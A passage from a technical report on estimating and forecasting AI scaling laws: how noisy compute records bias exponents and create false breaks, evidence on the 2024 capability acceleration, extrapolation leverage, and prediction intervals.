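Noise in recorded compute can create a break even if the amount of noise never changes. Splitting the five years of the synthetic example in half lowers the reliability ratio in each half to about 0.64, because a shorter period contains less of the upward trend. Both exponents come out near 0.095, but the two fitted lines do not meet. Average compute is 1.5 orders of magnitude higher in the second half, which lowers true log excess loss by 0.225, and a slope of 0.095 accounts for only about 0.143 of that. The second line therefore lies about 0.08 lower, as if better methods had suddenly cut excess loss by 17 percent. This gap produced the F of 7.3. Adding a date control removes the gap and lowers both exponents to 0.075.

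When compute records become less accurate over time, they create a false break in the estimated exponent. Suppose the error in recorded log compute has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the first half of the sample and 0.75 in the second, because leading developers stop disclosing their training runs. Without a control for date, a constant exponent of 0.15 would appear to fall from about 0.13 to 0.07. Halving the excess loss would seem to take about 200 times as much compute in the first half and 39,000 times in the second. With 100 models, the Wald statistic for a change in slope would typically be about 14, well above the 8.68 needed to detect a break when searching for its date.

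The last column below gives the results if records stay accurate but the true exponent really does halve.

| | First half | Second half, worse records | Second half, true exponent halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression of loss on compute | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Reverse regression | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation of log excess loss | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Regressing loss on compute gives the same lower slope whether the exponent has fallen or the compute records have become noisier. The reverse regression, of compute on loss, can help separate the two cases because noise in compute leaves its estimate unchanged. If only the forward slope falls, noisier records are therefore the more likely cause. This check requires the scatter in the loss to stay about the same, and in small samples the difference between 0.19 and 0.15 could easily be chance.

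A more direct remedy is to divide each segment's estimated exponent by that segment's reliability ratio. The ratios here are 0.875 and 0.4375, and the corrected exponent is 0.15 in both halves. Another remedy is to repeat the test on models whose developers published their compute. If the break disappears, errors in the compute records probably caused it, though developers who publish may differ from those who don't.

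### The 2024 acceleration

The break that AI researchers discuss most is an apparent acceleration in capability in 2024. It is a change in how many index points the best models gain per year, not in a compute exponent. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the scores of the best models at each date, on the original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fitted slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year in April 2024.

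That result is compatible with an unchanged exponent. Capability can grow faster because compute grows faster, because methods improve faster, or because each tenfold increase in compute adds more capability. In the Llama families, capability rose by about 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, compute alone could explain the whole acceleration only if its growth rose from fivefold a year to almost fortyfold, and no compute estimate suggests anything close to that. If compute growth stayed at fivefold and methods improved at the same pace as before, the gain per tenfold increase would have to more than double, to about 0.87. Faster improvement in methods could also explain the acceleration, and a regression on the date cannot distinguish this from a larger gain per tenfold increase in compute.

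Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if all models sped up. On data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6. In the real data, the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 for an alarm. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7.

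Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on the index itself, with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The fit uses only the 17 that set a new record. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the break on April 8, 2024. BIC was 47.0 with a break and 50.4 without, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the break. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

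This is moderate evidence of a break. Epoch AI's published scores imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. The ordinary 5 percent threshold is 4.6, but Andrews gives 9.1 for a break date found by searching the middle 80 percent of the sample, and that is only a rough guide for a trend with 17 points. Only six of the records came before the break, and four of those are from the four months up to March 2022. Their scores are also very uncertain, with an interval of 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

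A gradual acceleration fits nearly as well as a break. Epoch AI left smooth curves for later work. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 scores has a slope that rises steadily from about 6 to 16 points a year. Its BIC is 48.6, which is 1.6 higher than the break model's, a difference too small to favour either shape.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The curves included a straight line, a line with a break, several smooth accelerations, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. This is a better test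 than BIC because fitting noise in the earlier data doesn't reduce a curve's errors on later data.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves did about as well on individual measures, so the comparison is stronger evidence for faster progress than for any particular shape. A jump may also explain why the estimated break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, and the fit can compensate by bending earlier.

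### Objections to the acceleration

One objection is that the kink could be an artifact of the index's scale. Shrinking every index point above about 127 by a factor of 1.85 would remove the kink and keep all the models in the same order. Only the assumed S-shaped link between capability and test scores rules out this rescaling. But the rescaling would have to apply to every model in that range, including those that are not reasoning models. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137 in February 2025, only 11 points above the first GPT-4 two years earlier. Reasoning models gained almost 15 points in eleven months, from o1-preview to GPT-5. The two ranges of scores overlap only slightly, so this comparison weakens the objection but does not refute it.

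The choice of benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Many of the tests introduced around 2024 measure mathematics, coding and multi-step problem solving, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them could give these skills more weight in the index and make an ordinary improvement look like an acceleration. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and its move to version 1.1 also steepened its trend, so its agreement with the index is less independent than it looks. Ho and colleagues checked whether models scored higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on others, and found a difference of 0.12 units, about what random groupings of benchmarks would produce. This is evidence against selective reporting, but it does not test whether the mix of skills in the index has changed.

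Epoch AI accepts part of this criticism. The three measures that accelerated emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. AI progress in writing or legal advice may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML is the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration, but still a reason not to assume one.

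The readings from late 2026 are the best test so far, because none of the fits to the 2025 data could use them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, and the previous record was 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Extending the three curves fitted to the 17 earlier records to the date of Fable 5.2 gives:

| Curve | Forecast for November 2026 |
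|---|---|
| Straight line | 161 |
| Two lines with a break in April 2024 | 169 |
| Quadratic | 171 |

The straight-line forecast misses by 13 points, which is strong evidence that progress since 2024 has been faster than the 2021–2025 average. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed how it fits the index in 2026. The new score is also not enough to tell whether there was a break or a gradual acceleration, because the forecasts for both are close to it and somewhat low.

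Fable 5.2 beat the two-line forecast by 5 points, but the data so far can be explained without a second acceleration. *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers cases where very few observations, perhaps only one, follow the possible change. With so few observations, the Chow test relies on normally distributed errors. Andrews's test instead compares the latest miss with misses over equally long stretches earlier in the sample. In a simplified version of this test, three of the 17 earlier records missed the fitted line by more than Fable 5.2 did, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. All three date from 2023 or before, when scores were less certain.

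### How much data a piecewise exponent needs

Release dates are known exactly, so a trend over time is not attenuated. A break in a compute exponent is harder to detect because noisy records shrink both slopes and the difference between them. The table gives the number of models each segment needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, using the synthetic example with a date control.

| Change in true exponent | Perfect records, known date | Noisy records, known date | Noisy records, unknown date |
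|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.075 | 28 | 95 | about 170 |
| 0.15 to 0.12 | 170 | 670 | about 1,200 |

Existing datasets are large enough to detect a halving of the exponent, but mostly too small to detect a fall of one fifth. Differences in method between developers further increase the number of models needed. If they increased the scatter in log excess loss from 0.05 to 0.15, detecting the smaller change at a known date would take about 3,500 models per segment. A wider range of compute at each date would reduce these numbers, which is another advantage of including small models.

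Failing to find a break is therefore poor evidence that the exponent has stayed the same. A confidence interval for the difference between the exponents before and after the possible break is more informative, because it shows how large a change is consistent with the data. Each segment also needs its own estimate of the error in recorded compute.

If the date is uncertain, it is better to report the slopes for a range of dates than for the best one alone. Here are the results for the 17 index records, with dates chosen from Epoch AI's 90 percent interval:

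| Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10.9 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 237 |
| March 2023 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 1.6 | 215 |
| October 2023 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 169 |
| April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 | 138 |
| August 2024 | 9.0 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 154 |

The pace rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0 at every candidate break date, so the speedup does not depend on choosing the right month. The slope after the break is less certain, ranging from 12 to 17 points a year. A break in March 2023 fits little better than no break, and excluding that date narrows the range to 14–17 points.

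## From a fitted exponent to a forecast

The best exponent for a forecast depends on where the new model's compute figure comes from. In the synthetic example, the true exponent is 0.15, but fitting to noisy records gives 0.12, which is the better choice for some forecasts.

### Which slope to use

Suppose a database lists one more model from the same population, with the usual error in its record, at three orders of magnitude more compute than the sample mean. Records that high are mostly overestimates. If log compute is roughly normally distributed, the model's true compute is on average only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 orders above the mean. Its log excess loss should then be 0.15 × 2.4 = 0.36 lower than at the mean, which makes its excess loss 44 percent of the level there. The uncorrected exponent gives the same answer when applied to the recorded compute, since 0.12 × 3 is also 0.36.

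A developer planning a run of the same size knows its compute, so the forecast doesn't need to allow for error in that figure. Log excess loss should fall by 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, which takes excess loss to 35 percent of its level at the mean. The uncorrected exponent would again predict 44 percent, which is now about a quarter too high.

Future models rarely come from the same population as past ones, because average compute keeps growing. If it grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the typical model released five years after the middle of the sample is three orders of magnitude above the sample mean. Recorded compute at that level is then typical for its release date, so the true value is on average the same as the recorded one. The corrected slope is therefore the right one to forecast with, even though the recorded compute is noisy.

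A regression that includes the date can forecast well even when its exponent is badly wrong. In the synthetic example, where methods never improve, the fitted coefficients are 0.075 per order of magnitude of compute and 0.045 per year. The typical model five years after the middle of the sample uses 3 orders of magnitude more compute, so the regression gives 0.075 × 3 + 0.045 × 5 = 0.45, which is correct. The errors in the two coefficients cancel as long as compute stays on its trend.

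If compute stops growing when the data end, at 1.5 orders of magnitude above the mean, excess loss should stay at 60 percent of its level at the mean. But the same regression predicts 46 percent two and a half years later, because it still includes a yearly gain from better methods. Accurate forecasts during steady growth are therefore little reason to trust a regression's forecasts for a slowdown in compute or for a run far above the trend.

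### How the ends of the data steer a forecast

A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the observed losses, and *Small-Scale Experiments* uses this to show which training runs matter most. Let u₁ to u_K be the log compute of K runs, ū their mean, and S the sum of the squared distances from it. The fitted line passes through the average log loss at ū, and its slope is the sum of (u_j − ū) × y_j divided by S. The forecast at a new point u* equals the average log loss plus the slope times (u* − ū). Collecting everything that multiplies the log loss of run j gives its weight, or leverage:

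h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

For four evenly spaced runs, the weights are:

| Forecast | Smallest run | Second | Third | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step beyond the largest | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Three steps beyond | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

An error of 0.02 in the log loss of the largest run shifts the nearer forecast by 0.02 and the farther one by 0.032. The second run has little effect. The smallest run has a negative weight, so if its loss is too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast loss is too low.

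That mistake is likely because small models are harder to tune. In the paper's random searches over learning rates and other training settings, 7.9 percent of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. No scaling law was visible with four settings per model size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of larger ones. The law from the full search missed the loss at 268 million parameters by about 0.004 bits per character.

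Longer extrapolations were much less reliable. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data and then diverged, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor differed so much. This could even reverse a comparison between two designs. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and placing them before each block worked better at every size tested. Yet the fitted laws predicted that the other design would eventually do better when each design had its own fitted floor, but not when they shared one.

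Leverage also suggests how to divide a tuning budget. If there are four model sizes and a run at each takes four times as much compute as a run at the next smaller size, the paper's formula allocates about three times as much compute to the largest size as to the second largest, and almost none to the second smallest. The paper leaves testing this plan to future work.

In observational data, the largest models are among the points with the most leverage, and they are usually the ones whose compute outsiders know least about. Overestimating one model's compute by a factor of three affects a forecast roughly as much as overestimating its log excess loss by 0.07.

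### Prediction intervals outside the fitted range

Ordinary intervals can be far too narrow for extrapolation. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated training runs resembling those of the Pythia models and used least squares to predict losses beyond the fitted range. The nominal 95 percent intervals had joint coverage of only 61 percent. That shortfall is too large to ignore, though part of it may come from requiring several intervals to be right at once.

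Their alternative, split conformal prediction, sets the width of the interval from observed forecast errors. The researcher fits the law to some of the runs, predicts the others, and records how far off each prediction is on a log scale. With 19 such errors, the 18th smallest gives the margin for a 90 percent interval. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible ranks, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than that margin. The method doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution or that the scaling law is correct. In the simulation, its intervals contained 89.7 percent of the outcomes, against a target of 90.

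It does assume exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could swap places without changing the probabilities. A run far larger than any in the data violates this assumption. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that the guarantee does not control errors outside the range of the calibration data. The simulated coverage is encouraging, but a real scaling law may change shape in ways that the simulation did not include.

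Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, make the assumption more plausible by calibrating on extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the law to the lowest 40 percent, and record its errors on all the larger runs. They then repeat this with the cutoff raised 5 percentage points at a time, up to 85 percent. They build the interval from the collected errors, with separate margins above and below the forecast, so it can correct for a law that consistently predicts too high a loss. The interval still cannot account for errors from extrapolations longer than the data allow.

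Noisy compute records also break exchangeability. If a researcher calibrates a 90 percent interval on the synthetic example's records using the uncorrected slope, the margin is about 0.14 in log excess loss. For a planned run of known compute three orders of magnitude above the mean, the forecast is 0.09 too high, and the interval contains the outcome 83 percent of the time. At five orders of magnitude above the mean, coverage falls to 40 percent. The calibration errors come from models with noisy compute records near the sample mean, while the planned run's compute is known and far above the mean.

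### Adding up the uncertainty

An interval for a planned run should include both sampling noise and the uncertainty in the correction. The table below includes both for the synthetic example with 100 models and no date control. Each entry is a standard deviation in log10 excess loss.

| Source of uncertainty | One order above the mean | Three orders above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the run itself | 0.050 | 0.050 |
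| Sampling noise in the fitted line | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| Uncertain size of the compute errors | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Choice of instrument or smoother | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Possible break in the exponent | 0 | 0.056 |
| Total | 0.055 | 0.099 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares, which assumes that the parts are independent. The first two rows follow from the example, and the other three need judgement:

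- **Error size.** The researcher believes that the errors in log compute have a standard deviation of 0.5, give or take 0.1. This makes the corrected exponent uncertain by about 0.015.
- **Method.** Different corrections give exponents that differ by about 0.01, for instance because two compute estimates share some of their errors.
- **Break.** There is a one in four chance that the exponent rises or falls by half beyond 1.5 orders above the mean, which is where average compute stands when the data end.

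At one order of magnitude, the run's own scatter accounts for most of the uncertainty, so better estimates of the exponent would barely narrow the interval. The 90 percent interval for excess loss is 57 to 87 percent of the level at the mean. At three orders, the possible break contributes most, followed by the run's own scatter and the uncertain error size, and the interval is 24 to 52 percent. The ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for the uncorrected line at that point is much narrower, at 40 to 48 percent, and excludes the true value of 35 percent.

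The ranking at three orders of magnitude depends on the assumed chance of a break, which can hardly be estimated from the data. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in four, the break would contribute 0.036, less than either the run's scatter or the error size.

With a date control, the assumed error size matters much more for runs that depart from the trend. Suppose a developer trains the run just after the period covered by the data, when it would be 1.5 orders of magnitude above the trend. The forecast excess loss is 41 percent of the level at the mean if the researcher assumes an error of 0.4, and 24 percent with an error of 0.6. Without the date control, the same two assumptions give 39 and 31 percent. A better estimate of the error in the compute records would improve such a forecast more than adding models would.

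The table's entries are also calculated on the assumption that the power law holds, but the choice of formula can affect the forecast too. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute from runs that used less. Its own formula, in which the effects of size and data interact, had an average error of 0.60 percent, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. Bryant and Liu likewise found that a different formula cut the Chinchilla formula's error on large Farseer runs by about three quarters. For a model like Chinchilla, an error of 2.3 percent in raw loss is 18 percent of the excess loss, or about 0.07 on the table's scale, which is larger than any single entry.

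### Forecasts checked against their outcomes

Some forecasts of training loss have been very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models, preregistered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 operations. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and required 300 times less compute than the run.

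If the model's loss and floor were similar to Chinchilla's, an error of 0.2 percent in the loss would be about 1.6 percent of the excess loss. An exponent wrong by 0.003 would produce an error of that size over an extrapolation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. But the exponent could be off by more, because an error in the floor can offset an error in the exponent. The result is therefore good evidence for the fitted curve as a whole but weaker evidence for the exponent γ.

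*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success for models trained on particle-physics data. A fit to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards with up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 percent and the maximum was 0.66 percent.

In both cases, one team trained all the models by a consistent method and knew their compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* expects extrapolation to work under these conditions, provided that the errors on held-out runs show no trend. Neither forecast tests a correction for noisy compute, and nobody appears to have published a corrected exponent from observational data and then compared its forecast with the outcome.

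An accurate loss forecast may also be a poor guide to what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance improved smoothly as loss fell in one group's experiments but changed direction in another's.

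Marin deals with part of this problem by forecasting benchmark results in two steps. It first predicts the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, then converts that probability into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Below about 10^21 operations, scores stay near chance while the probabilities improve smoothly, so a fit to the scores of small models would miss the improvement. The second step adds error beyond the 0.2 percent error for loss.
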